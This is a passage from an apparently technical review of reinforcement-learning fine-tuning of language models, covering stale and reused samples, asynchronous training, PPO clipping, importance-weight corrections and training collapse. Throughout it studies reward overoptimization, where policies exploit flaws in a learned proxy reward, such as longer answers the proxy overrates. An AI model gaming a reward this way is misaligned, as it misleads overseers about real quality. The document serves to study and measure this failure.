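Noukhovitch and colleagues then used online DPO to train policies with 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, each against the 410-million-parameter proxy, and recorded the final win rate and perplexity for every N from 1 to 64. For the smallest policy, the results were widely spread, and the runs with N = 16 and N = 32 ended far from the best combination of win rate and drift. For the largest policy, even the N = 64 run ended close to the best combination.

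A larger policy therefore tolerates older samples, possibly for at least two reasons. Each update may change a larger policy's output less, so its samples are effectively fresher. Or a larger policy may learn so much faster that even the slowest run nearly finishes within 256 updates, an explanation that doesn't involve resistance to exploitation. Measuring the divergence between the policy that generated each mini-batch and the policy that trained on it would help distinguish the two explanations.

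The scattered results for the smallest policy also limit how far the PPO result generalizes. Bartoldson and colleagues take these experiments as evidence that staler samples can lower the win rate or increase drift from the reference. More drift at the same win rate would be a worse trade-off. There is a theoretical reason to expect more drift from DPO in particular, since the squared term in its loss acts like a KL penalty only when the samples come from the current policy.

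In this experiment, enlarging the policy reduced the penalty for staleness, but enlarging the proxy did not. With a 410-million-parameter policy, runs using a 1- or 2.8-billion-parameter proxy reached the same win rate with less drift, as expected from Gao and colleagues' results. But stale runs still did not catch up with fresh ones, and at N = 64 the smallest proxy gave the highest win rate. Developers therefore have little reason to expect a better reward model to solve problems caused by old samples.

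### One update behind

In one-step asynchronous training, every sample is one update old. On the summarization task, with policy and proxy of equal size, online DPO trained this way matched the synchronous version's final win rate and drift at all three sizes. At 2.8 billion parameters it was 25% faster, although part of the gain came from faster text-generation software that the synchronous runs did not use.

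In the largest test, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 human-written demonstrations and sampled three more answers to each prompt. GPT-4o judged all six pairs of the human answer and these three, and they trained a reward model on its judgements. They then ran online DPO and PPO on 100,000 samples each, both synchronously and asynchronously, and GPT-4o compared the final policies' answers with human ones on held-out prompts.

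| Training | Win rate | Average response length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 31.8% | 198 |
| Synchronous online DPO | 57.2% | 286 |
| Asynchronous online DPO | 57.2% | 291 |
| Synchronous PPO | 53.0% | 220 |
| Asynchronous PPO | 52.6% | 229 |

The paper does report the proxy reward for this comparison. The two online DPO runs reached about the same reward-model score with similar KL, and the judge that had labelled the proxy's training data rated them equally good. This is the closest these experiments come to directly measuring the proxy–gold gap, and one update of staleness didn't widen it.

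However, the test is not demanding, because one update is a small change in a run of hundreds, and the summarization runs had already differed little between N = 1 and N = 2. Both DPO policies also write answers about 45% longer than the supervised model's, while the human answers average only 180 tokens. Some of that extra length may be exploitation. If GPT-4o rates long answers higher, the proxy will have learned the same preference from GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o as judge will not penalize it. The comparison can show only that asynchronous training did not make the lengthening noticeably worse.

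The size of the time saving is uncertain. The paper's main figure is 38%, from 230 minutes to 142, but a second table in its appendix gives 213 and 154 minutes for what appear to be the same runs, a saving of 28%. For PPO, the saving was 12%. The method was practical enough that developers later used it for Tulu 3, a family of open models.

### Refreshing the generator every few updates

Lanchantin and colleagues tested a wider range of staleness on a model of the same size. In their semi-online DPO, a separate copy of the policy generates the responses and receives the latest weights every s updates. The samples are therefore up to s − 1 updates old, as with N = s. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the copy is never refreshed.

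| Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Never (offline) | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |

Refreshing the samples every 10 updates (s = 10) closes almost the entire gap between offline and online training. The one clear exception is Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, where s = 10 scores 7 points below fully online training, well outside the reported confidence intervals. It is unclear whether staleness caused this drop, since there is almost no difference on the same benchmark with the other judge, and s = 10 scores higher than s = 5 on AlpacaEval 2.

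A refresh every 100 updates (s = 100) was too unstable on this task. With 1,000 prompts and 32 per update, this means about three passes over the prompts using responses from a single frozen policy. In mathematics, where a program checks the answers, s = 100 worked about as well as s = 1, scoring 58.9% on Math500 against 58.7%.

The learned reward model may not explain the difference, because the settings also differed. The mathematics runs used a β of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for chat, and they updated the reference policy whenever they refreshed the generating copy. They also used a much larger epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimizer that dampens updates when gradients are small. Lanchantin and colleagues found that raising epsilon prevented many sudden failures. The chat runs may therefore have broken down at s = 100 because their settings restrained the policy less.

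They don't describe how the proxy reward behaved in the unstable runs, so these could be cases of overoptimization or of training collapse. Collapse is possible at much lower staleness. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) shows a reasoning run, trained without a KL penalty on samples 10 updates old, in which both reward and accuracy fell abruptly.

Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses grow longer in the semi-online chat runs, as they had in the online ones. Their results show that a few updates of staleness do little harm to final quality, but without KL figures we can't tell whether the policies drifted more.

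### Where the tolerance ends

Tang and colleagues provide the best evidence that enough disorder in the samples lowers the win rate at a given KL. Fully shuffling the saved pairs from an online run removed most of the online advantage. In an appendix, they shuffled the pairs to varying degrees, from not at all to completely, and trained a new policy on each version. With a little shuffling, the curve of win rate against KL stayed close to the online curve. With more, the win rate dropped at a given KL. They estimated KL itself, so this result avoids the problems of perplexity. They don't say how far a pair could move before the curve began to fall.

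This seems to contradict the PPO result, in which even N = 64 left the curve unchanged. Part of the explanation may be that the two designs handle the policy's mistakes differently. In the N-mini-batch design, the policy regularly generates new samples, so if it has drifted towards some poor type of response, that type appears in the next round and the proxy can give it a low score. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which applied the same design to problems with checkable answers, using values of N up to 128, notes that the generating policy still catches up with the trained one every N updates.

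A policy trained on replayed data never gets this correction. All its samples came from another policy, and once they are shuffled, the two policies no longer develop in parallel. If the new policy drifts towards responses that the old one never generated, no later batch will contain them. Shuffled replay is therefore closer to offline training than its average staleness suggests, and the number of updates between refreshes may matter more than the age of a typical sample. But the losses also differed, so PPO's clip could account for some of the contrast.

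Bartoldson and colleagues tested a system that combines recent samples with replay. Several machines generate responses with slightly old copies of the policy and store them in a shared buffer, from which another machine draws training samples. The loss, called trajectory balance, does not assume that the current policy wrote them. For each of K responses to a prompt, it computes

e = r(x, y)/β − log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ),

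and training minimizes the variance of e across the K responses. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, e is the same for every response, so the variance is zero no matter where the responses came from. With two responses, the loss resembles IPO's, except that the difference in proxy scores sets the target margin.

On the summarization task, using the same 410-million-parameter models and gold model as Noukhovitch and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues' system reached a win rate of 86% at a perplexity of 1.13. On-policy online DPO had reached 85% at the same perplexity, and on-policy PPO 86% at 1.14. Old samples evidently don't rule out a good trade-off between win rate and perplexity, but such small differences are weak evidence that the new system is better. Bartoldson and colleagues also present a frontier on which their system clearly beats online DPO, but the comparison is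 uneven. They got the points for their own system by varying the length of training, the number of generating machines and the schedule of the KL penalty, and those for online DPO only by making its samples staler.

Trajectory balance has the same limitation as DPO because it depends only on differences between the sampled responses. It should therefore still need a supply of recent samples, and one further test suggests that it does.

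The generating machines exchange data and weights with the training machine every k updates. They generate a batch during one interval, and training uses it in the next, so the newest samples are at most 2k − 1 updates old. For each prompt, the system draws from these newest samples with probability m, and otherwise from the whole buffer, where a sample can be almost as old as the run. The win rate was 80% with m = 0.6 and 82% with m = 0.5, but 67% with m = 0.4.

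That pattern resembles the one from partial shuffling, with little effect at first and then a sharp drop. But Bartoldson and colleagues don't report the drift for these three runs, so the worst run may have done worse than the others at the same drift, or it may only have drifted less. Lowering m also changes more than the age of the samples. A run with a lower m draws from the whole buffer more often, and those draws are selected partly by proxy reward. It therefore trains more often on the responses with the highest proxy rewards, including any whose rewards are too high.

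## Does training several times on the same batch increase exploitation?

A run that keeps returning to high-scoring responses in a buffer trains on old samples, some of them repeatedly. Many developers repeat samples deliberately, because generating text usually takes much longer than updating the policy. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 309 hours, including 223 for generation and 27 for policy updates. A second pass over each batch would have added little to the total.

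Reuse is easy to confuse with staleness, because both put several updates between one round of generation and the next. A policy that trains once on each of eight mini-batches and one that trains eight times on a single mini-batch both make eight updates, and both finish on samples that are seven updates old. But in the second case each response has contributed to all eight updates. The Skywork report writes the number of updates per round as

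(prompts in the batch ÷ prompts per update) × passes over the batch.

Raising the first factor makes samples older. Raising the second makes them older and also repeats them.

Some papers use "reuse" both for making many updates per round of sampling and for training on the same response several times. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) describe their method in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* as extensive data reuse, but they train on each response once. They raise only the number of updates per round, to 1,024 or more, so their experiments concern staleness.

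### What PPO's clip stops

Suppose PPO trains on one response for four epochs with ε = 0.2, and the proxy scores the response highly enough to give it a positive advantage. The table shows made-up probabilities for two of the response's tokens during training.

| Epoch | First token: probability (ratio) | Second token: probability (ratio) | Tokens with a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 (1.00) | 0.500 (1.00) | Both |
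| 2 | 0.112 (1.12) | 0.520 (1.04) | Both |
| 3 | 0.125 (1.25) | 0.545 (1.09) | Second only |
| 4 | 0.132 (1.32) | 0.570 (1.14) | Second only |

By the third epoch, the first token's ratio is 1.25, above the clipping limit of 1.2. Its objective is now min(1.25A, 1.2A) = 1.2A, a constant, so its gradient is zero. Its probability still rises before the fourth epoch because the second token's gradient changes weights that both tokens share. Momentum in the optimizer can have the same effect. Clipping does not bring the ratio back down to 1.2.

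Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Stop Reusing* that if other updates happen to make a token in a badly scored response more likely, its ratio can pass 1.2 without triggering the clip. The gradient that pushes the token back down is multiplied by this ratio. If the token's probability has grown from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the gradient is 100 times its usual size, and a few rare tokens can dominate the update. Each further pass over the batch gives the ratios more time to grow.

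The clip also treats every token separately. If all 50 tokens of a summary rise to a ratio of 1.2, none has passed the limit, but the whole summary has become 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, times more likely. Tian and colleagues found a related problem in responses that training makes less likely. Once one token of such a response is extremely unlikely, the policy would almost never reach the tokens that follow, but their ratios may still be normal, so the clip leaves their gradients active. In runs with very stale samples and a loosened clip, ignoring these later tokens prevented collapse, while ignoring only the extremely unlikely ones did not.

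None of this limits total KL, because each new batch resets every ratio to 1. If a token's probability rises 20% per batch, it can go from 0.001 to 0.9 in 38 batches. Reuse also weakens the KL penalty if the code computes it only once, when the policy writes the response, because in later epochs on the same batch the penalty doesn't account for how far the policy has moved since.

The clip also does not limit the effect of errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates a response, the advantage is positive and PPO raises the probability of the response's tokens, just as it would for a good response. With a single update on each fresh mini-batch, these probabilities may change by much less than the 20% the clip allows. Further epochs let them change more based on the same scores, including the wrong ones.

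### More win rate per sample, but more drift

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested mini-batch reuse on their summarization task, for the case where generation is slower than training and would leave the training chips idle. The policy generated one mini-batch at a time and took one, two or three updates on it. At 410 million and 1 billion parameters, more updates gave a higher gold win rate for the same number of generated samples. The researchers don't claim this benefit for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy. At all three sizes, runs with more updates per mini-batch drifted further from the supervised model for the same win rate.

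The paper calls the extra updates "PPO epochs" but doesn't name the loss. The runs used the paper's asynchronous summarization set-up, which trained with online DPO, and the paper's PPO settings list only one epoch. The result therefore almost certainly concerns online DPO, without PPO's clipping.

Gold reward at a given drift is one measure of exploitation, and by that measure reuse increased exploitation. But the comparison uses only the final points of the runs, so reuse may have just moved the policy further along the same KL–reward curve. Near the top of such a curve, gold reward barely changes as drift grows. On the made-up curve from the first section, gold reward is 1.74 at 12 nats and 1.75 at 30 nats, on either side of the peak. Two runs that followed this curve and ended at these points would have nearly the same gold reward at very different drift. Complete curves for each T, with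 several runs per setting, would show whether reuse worsened the trade-off itself.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried the opposite case, where training is slower than generation. The policy wrote K = 4 responses to each prompt instead of two, and online DPO trained only on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This roughly doubled the difference in proxy reward within a pair, close to the factor of 1.8 expected for normally distributed scores. Learning became so much faster that they halved both the learning rate and the number of updates. The policies still reached the same gold win rate in just over half the time, but with more drift. The extra drift was smaller for larger policies but still visible at 2.8 billion parameters.

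This variant makes one update on each pair, so a worse trade-off doesn't require reuse. The cause is less clear. DPO uses only the ranking of a pair, not the size of the difference in reward, so a doubled difference doesn't directly double the size of the update. The larger difference probably makes the pairs more consistent, since the best and worst of four responses differ more reliably in whatever the proxy rewards, including both real quality and features it overrates, such as length.

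Choosing more extreme responses doesn't necessarily increase drift per unit of improvement. With normally distributed scores, the best of two responses averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four averages 1.03. The corresponding best-of-n policies have KL divergences of 0.19 and 0.64 nats, so the gain divided by the square root of KL is almost the same for both, at 1.28 and 1.29. If the chosen responses' gold scores rose in proportion to their proxy scores, imitating them would therefore move both policies along about the same curve. The higher drift with K = 4 may come from how DPO uses the pairs, or from proxy errors that are more common among extreme scores.

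### Reuse, age or the loss?

In the same paper, PPO runs with different amounts of staleness followed roughly the same curve of win rate against drift. This experiment differs from the one on repeated samples in several other ways, so comparing the two doesn't establish that old samples are harmless and repeated ones are not.

The T experiment also changed the age of the samples. With T = 1, every sample in the asynchronous set-up is one update old. If the generating copy receives new weights once per mini-batch, then with T = 3 the samples are three updates old at their first use and five at their last. In the staleness experiment, samples of similar ages did little harm to PPO, but online DPO's results for the smallest policy varied widely. Age may therefore explain some of the extra drift.

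Reusing batches also changes the number of updates. The staleness runs all took 256, whereas a run with T = 3 on the same number of samples takes 768. Unless the learning rate is lowered to compensate, the policy can move up to three times as far. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* that the highest learning rate at which training stays stable is roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes of the generating policy. Their runs tested stability rather than exploitation, but they suggest that the same learning rate is a harsher setting for runs with more reuse. A run of 768 updates on fresh samples would show whether the extra drift depends on repetition at all.

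The loss may matter as well. DPO has no clip, so the weight on a pair's gradient falls only as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, as in these summarization runs, the weight falls to half its initial value when the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 11 nats, which means the odds between them have changed by a factor of about 59,000. Three updates on a pair will rarely change the odds nearly that much, so the second and third are likely to have almost as much weight as the first. With T = 3, the policy also takes two more steps before a new mini-batch can show whether probability has moved to responses outside the pairs.

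There is some evidence that old samples can hurt PPO too. In *ODIN* (2024), a paper on reward models that favor long answers, the experimenters ran PPO with batches of 32, 64 or 256 samples and used 32 samples per update, so larger batches meant older samples. Larger batches made long responses more likely, although the experimenters had expected them to reduce exploitation because an older policy has had less time to learn the proxy's flaws. Among policies whose responses were about as long as the supervised model's, those trained with larger batches also did worse according to an LLM judge.

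*ODIN* plots quality against response length, not KL, so its results don't directly contradict the shared curve that Noukhovitch and colleagues found. Length can rise because of exploitation without adding much to a measure such as perplexity. The comparison also takes the best results from a large sweep of other settings. But it does weaken the idea that PPO is safe from stale samples and that only reuse causes trouble. (*ODIN* did not test reuse. It notes that with batches of 32 every ratio equals 1, which is only true if training uses each sample once.)

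### Fitting the noise in one batch

Training repeatedly on the same batch gives the policy more opportunity to overfit the particular responses in it, an effect that sample age alone does not have. Some errors in a proxy are systematic. If it overrates long answers, every fresh batch will contain the same error, and a policy can learn to exploit it without seeing any response twice. Other errors affect only a few responses, for instance when the proxy overrates a summary because of an odd phrase. If the policy trains on each response once, such an error has a small effect on one update, and unrelated errors in the next batch partly cancel it. With three passes, the same error can influence the policy three times before new samples arrive.

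Even with a perfect reward, training can fit noise, because a small batch gives only a rough estimate of which responses do better than average. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) measures this effect in a small simulation, with 256 samples per batch and one, four or eight updates on each batch. Reuse made the final policies slightly more concentrated on a few responses. The largest error was 0.025 with four updates and 0.074 with eight, whereas the policies produced by the two training methods being compared were 0.50 to 1.10 apart. At most 2.9% of samples reached the clipping limit. The effect was small in this simulation, which has none of the shared structure of a language model.

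Perplexity can miss this kind of narrowing, so Noukhovitch and colleagues may have underestimated how much drift reuse adds.

### Reuse on problems with checkable answers

Most of the recent tests of reuse involve training models to reason, using GRPO and a program that checks the final answer. The Skywork report compares the two ways of making more updates per round in a 7-billion-parameter model. The baseline run makes one update per round on a batch of 64 prompts. The other runs make two or four, either by splitting the batch into smaller mini-batches or by repeating all of it. The report evaluates each run on held-out mathematics and programming problems.

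Both changes made the model's entropy fall to a very low value within a few training steps, meaning its responses became much less varied. Its test scores then stopped improving consistently. The run with one update per batch learned more slowly but eventually did better. Runs that made one update on 16 or 32 fresh prompts kept their entropy and also ended ahead, so smaller mini-batches alone did not cause the problem.

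The experimenters then generated more samples, raising the batch from 64 prompts to 256 and splitting it into four updates. Entropy still fell just as fast or faster, which is evidence against the idea that the policy narrowed only because it had too few samples. However, they trained on each response only once, so this test doesn't rule out overfitting when training repeats a batch.

Miao and colleagues studied reuse alone, on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tasks from mathematics to shopping on a simulated website. Repeating each batch a fixed number of times sped up early learning, but performance then dropped severely, often before reaching the final level of the run without reuse. In a test with one, two, three and four updates per batch, runs with few updates were stable, while those with more learned faster and then collapsed. Runs without reuse showed no sign of this collapse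 even over their full length, which suggests that it is caused by repetition and not by the number of updates alone.

These experiments measure performance on held-out problems, so the losses aren't just from memorizing the training prompts. But the experiments can't show whether reuse increases exploitation of a learned reward, because their training reward comes from a program and there is no proxy–gold gap to measure. The Skywork runs also had no KL penalty, and neither paper plots quality against drift from the reference policy. A preference-trained policy could lose variety in the same way without exploiting the reward model any more than before, or could exploit it steadily while its entropy stays high.

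The effect of the clip also differs between the two settings. In *ODIN*, a smaller ε improved the judge's score at a given response length by about 2.5 points, at least without a cap on rewards. In the Skywork experiments, loosening the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.25 or 1.265 prevented the fall in entropy and raised test scores, but at 1.28 entropy rose sharply and the benefit disappeared. A tighter clip may help when high rewards are often wrong, while a looser one helps a model keep trying unusual answers that a program can check. The two studies differ in too many ways to test this explanation directly, but they give little reason to copy a clip setting from reasoning to preference training.

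Miao and colleagues propose varying the number of updates per batch, up to a maximum of four. Their method monitors the gradient of the model's output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. If this gradient jumps far above its recent values, the method discards the update and generates a new batch. The method matched or slightly exceeded the final performance of training without reuse, and reached that performance with as little as a third of the generated samples. KL from the generating policy, the share of clipped tokens and the gradient of the whole model gave no clear signal when collapse began.

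The method detects a sudden breakdown, but overoptimization can develop gradually while the proxy reward keeps rising. For example, there is no particular reason to expect the output layer's gradient to jump when a policy starts writing longer summaries that the proxy overrates. A developer who repeats batches in preference training would still need an independent measure of quality to decide when to stop.

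## Do large asynchronous runs show more exploitation, or a different failure?

In the experiments on staleness and reuse, the experimenters set the samples' age. In a large asynchronous system, a sample's age depends on how long the response took to generate and how long it then waited to be used in training, and it can reach tens of updates. Studies of training at such lags mostly report a sudden fall in the reward being optimized, which differs from overoptimization, where that reward keeps rising.

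### How samples age in a large system

A synchronous system generates a batch of responses, waits for the slowest one to finish, and then trains on the batch. Response lengths vary enormously in reasoning and tool-use tasks, so most machines can sit idle much of the time. In an asynchronous system, the generating machines run continuously and put finished responses in a pool. The training machines take a batch from the pool whenever they are ready, and periodically send updated weights back to the generating machines.

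*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* divides the resulting lag into the updates that pass while a machine is writing a response and those that pass while the finished response waits in the pool. Some systems replace a machine's weights in the middle of a response, so a single response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. Suppose versions 10, 11, 12 and 13 each write a quarter of a response, and training uses it at version 18. The quarters are then 8, 7, 6 and 5 updates old, for an average of 6.5, of which 1.5 comes from writing and 5 from waiting.

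If generation outpaces training, the pool of waiting responses grows, and every update makes each response in it one update older. The surplus doesn't speed up training, because the training machines are already fully used. The paper's method, PACE, discards responses when the pool is too full. It tends to discard those that have waited longest, but it is less likely to discard a response that took a long time to write if the updated policy would still write its opening with similar probability. On mathematical reasoning, PACE matched synchronous training with 47% less GPU time.

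Other systems cap the lag directly. AReaL, an asynchronous system for training reasoning models, limits how far generation can run ahead of training. DORA, a similar system, keeps a limited number of policy versions and replaces the oldest only after collecting all its responses. A tight cap can leave machines idle. Discarding responses that exceed the cap avoids this, but He, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* that it removes mostly long responses, because these take longest to generate.

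That bias could confound an experiment on exploitation. Many proxies overrate long answers, so a cap that discards long answers might keep the policy from lengthening its responses. A run with a tight cap would then show less exploitation because its samples were short, and researchers could mistake this for an effect of freshness.

### Telling collapse from overoptimization

Three effects of staleness can all leave a policy with less gold reward than a fresh run would have given it.

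| Effect | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower learning | Rises slowly | Rises slowly | Throughout the run |
| Overoptimization | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls | Usually gradual |
| Training collapse | Falls | Falls | Abrupt |

A plot of gold reward against proxy reward distinguishes overoptimization from collapse. When a policy overoptimizes, proxy reward rises while gold reward falls, whereas both fall when it collapses. A KL–reward curve is not enough to tell them apart, because in both cases gold reward can fall as the policy moves away from its reference.

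Song and colleagues define collapse in asynchronous GRPO as an abrupt, severe drop in the average reward of the training responses, and use held-out accuracy as supporting evidence. Their reward comes from a program that checks final answers. If the policy starts to write nonsense, the program gives it zero, so the breakdown will show up in the reward.

A learned reward model's scores for broken text could be almost anything, because the model was trained on comparisons of fluent responses. If unstable training pushed the policy into a kind of broken text that the proxy happened to overrate, proxy reward would rise while gold reward fell. Instability that appears as collapse in mathematics could therefore look like overoptimization in preference training.

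### Why old samples make updates unreliable

The importance weights described earlier make old samples stand in for fresh ones on average. For a response written by an older policy µ, the weight under the current policy π is

w = π(y | x) / µ(y | x),

which is the product of the ratios for the individual tokens. Within a single batch, these weights can differ enormously.

If every token has become 2% more likely, a 100-token response has a weight of 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7, and a 1,000-token response has a weight of about 400 million. If every token has become 2% less likely, these weights are about 0.13 and 0.000000002.

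These are extreme cases, because all the tokens change in the same direction. If each token's ratio were randomly 2% above or below 1, the changes would largely cancel, and a 1,000-token response would typically have a weight between 0.5 and 2. Real updates probably fall between the two cases, since a policy adopting a new style changes the probabilities of many tokens together.

The effective sample size, or ESS, measures how much a few large weights dominate a batch:

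ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of responses in the batch when all weights are equal, and is about 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest. Take a batch of 64 responses in which 63 have a weight of 1. If the last has a weight of 7, the ESS is about 44. If its weight is 400 million, the ESS is barely above 1, and the other 63 responses have almost no effect on the gradient estimate. Under mild conditions, the variance of that estimate is proportional to 1/ESS, so the second batch gives an estimate about as noisy as a single response would.

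The ESS depends strongly on response length. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a large batch, the ESS is then about e^(−0.01T) times the batch size, where T is the number of tokens. This gives 61% of the batch size for a 50-token summary, 8% for a 250-token chat answer, and less than 0.005% for 1,000 tokens of reasoning. This crude model suggests that the same lag is much more dangerous for long reasoning than for the short summaries used in most experiments on overoptimization.

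The collapse mentioned earlier from *Stable Asynchrony* happened while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was training on mathematics problems. The ESS fell first. Then the KL divergence between the generating policy and the current one jumped, and training reward and held-out accuracy dropped together. (This KL is measured from a recent copy of the policy, so it differs from the drift on the horizontal axis of a KL–reward curve.) The same pattern appeared on grade-school problems and an arithmetic puzzle.

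A fall in ESS does not always lead to collapse. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* introduces a loss, GGPO, that compares responses to the same prompt without using importance weights. In a run on a fixed set of responses, the ESS was below a thousandth of the sample size by update 160, but accuracy on MATH-500 kept rising until update 240, from 33.0% at the start to 59.8%, before declining. A low ESS means that the current policy has moved far from the one that generated the responses, which makes the update noisy only if the update relies on importance weights.

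Weights also don't correct the error that *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls advantage staleness. Suppose a response opens with a good idea and the old policy then makes an algebra mistake. The tokens that introduced the idea get a negative advantage, even if the current policy would have finished the solution correctly. Giving those tokens the right weight doesn't help, because their advantage still reflects what the old policy would have done next.

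### What the corrections give up

The simplest corrections limit large weights. Suppose four responses to a prompt have weights of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 6, and the limit is 1.2. Truncation lowers the 6 to 1.2, while masking drops that response. Both greatly reduce variance but introduce bias, because they discount the responses that the current policy has become much more likely to produce.

He et al. propose a method, GMC-GRPO, that caps the average weight for each prompt. The average here is 2, so the method multiplies all four weights by 0.6, giving 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 3.6 and lowering the average to 1.2. The responses keep their relative influence, but the prompt has less effect on the update. He et al. prove that, for fixed policies, the resulting bias disappears as the number of responses per prompt grows, whereas the bias from clipping each response separately can remain. However, the fourth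 response still dominates its group.

PPO and GRPO usually apply ratios to individual tokens, which avoids multiplying a thousand of them together. This biases the estimate because a token's ratio doesn't account for how much more or less likely the current policy is to reach that point in the response. With old samples, the usual clip can also remove a token's gradient before training has used the response. For example, a token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13 since the old policy wrote it has a ratio of 1.3, already above the limit of 1.2.

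This happens because the generating policy has two jobs in PPO's formula. It corrects for who wrote the response, and it is also the centre of the trust region, the range within which the clip lets the policy move. AReaL separates these jobs, as Hu and colleagues note. A loss of this kind uses a recent policy π_recent as the centre and maximizes

(π_recent/µ) · min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), with ρ = π/π_recent.

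In the example, the token now has a correction weight of 1.3 and a ratio ρ that starts at 1, so the model can learn from it. But the clip no longer limits the correction weight. Without truncation, that weight brings back the variance, while truncating it brings back some bias.

*Stable Asynchrony* adjusts the size of the step instead. Its method, VCPO, divides the batch's ESS ratio (ESS over batch size) by the ratio for fresh samples, then multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the result. If the ratio is 0.9 for fresh samples and 0.1 for the current batch, the learning rate falls to a third. The rule is adapted from a common practice of raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Smaller steps limit the damage from a noisy update, but its direction stays as noisy as before, and learning from stale batches is slower. VCPO also truncates weights at 8, so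 it keeps some truncation bias, and it subtracts a variance-minimizing baseline from the rewards.

COPC also corrects the advantage. It estimates a token's advantage from the step-by-step changes in predicted reward over the rest of the response, multiplying each later change by a clipped ratio. This gives the advantage under a compromise between the old policy and the current one, whereas exact ratios would give it under the current policy but with high variance. Hu and colleagues also show that errors in the weights and in the advantages multiply each other, so the best setting for one correction depends on the other.

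### When collapse happens

Song and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics using GRPO without extra corrections. The policy that generated samples received new weights every S updates. The table shows how many updates it took for each run to collapse. The results were identical for the two models.

| S | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
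|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

The highest stable learning rate fell as S rose. Every run in which S times the learning rate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run in which it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. The time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. The number of updates before collapse times the learning rate was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, as though the policy could move only a fixed distance before collapsing.

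A lower learning rate can postpone collapse without preventing it. At S = 32, reducing the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ let the run last ten times as long, but it still collapsed. With a slightly lower rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the 3-billion-parameter model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. Several unstable runs improved at first, so a long period of rising reward is weak evidence that a setting is stable.

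The collapse times are less exact than they appear in the table. Song and colleagues date a collapse by the first refreshed policy that shows the drop, so with S = 32, a collapse recorded at update 32 could have happened at any point in the first 32 updates. Most settings also had only one run, although three runs of the larger model at S = 32 gave the same times. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the same rule at S = 16 but lasted twice as long at each learning rate, so the distance depends on the model and the set-up.

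Their explanation is feedback, in which old samples can keep pushing the policy between refreshes in a direction it has already taken, when fresh samples would show that it had gone far enough. The analysis limits how large this error can be, but it has to assume that the error reinforces earlier movement. Successive gradients did point in similar directions before a collapse, which supports that assumption. This fits poorly with an explanation based on noise, since updates dominated by a few random responses should point in unrelated directions. Both explanations may be right for their own algorithms, because GRPO clips token ratios while *Stable Asynchrony* studied collapse with weights for whole responses.

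### How much lag the corrections tolerate

With VCPO, a 7-billion-parameter model trained stably with a lag of up to 128 updates and matched synchronous training. The lag of 128 was a stress test, since the gain in speed had already levelled off at a lag of 10. At a lag of 10, VCPO scored 71.6% on MATH-500, compared with 72.0% for synchronous training, and used 31% fewer GPU hours.

The method did less well when He and colleagues tested it. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 model in a simulated system where longer responses arrived later, with average lags of about 140 to 160 updates. The table gives accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

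| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.6% | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| VCPO | 38.8% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| Masking of whole responses (TIC-GRPO) | 37.8% | 51.8% | 58.0% |
| Capping of group averages (GMC-GRPO) | 41.5% | 56.2% | 59.6% |

VCPO improved on plain GRPO at every size but did far worse than simple masking on the two larger models. The two papers do not quite contradict each other, because a lag of at most 128 is milder than an average of 140. He et al. also had more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's. Still, a correction that works in one asynchronous system evidently can't be relied on to work in another.

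A separate experiment isolated the effect of age by making every sample exactly 0, 64 or 128 updates old. When samples were fresh, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached about the same final accuracy on MATH-500 with plain GRPO, masking or group capping. At a lag of 64 updates, masking and group capping both beat plain GRPO. At 128, group capping reached 59.0%, masking 55.4% and plain GRPO 35.3%.

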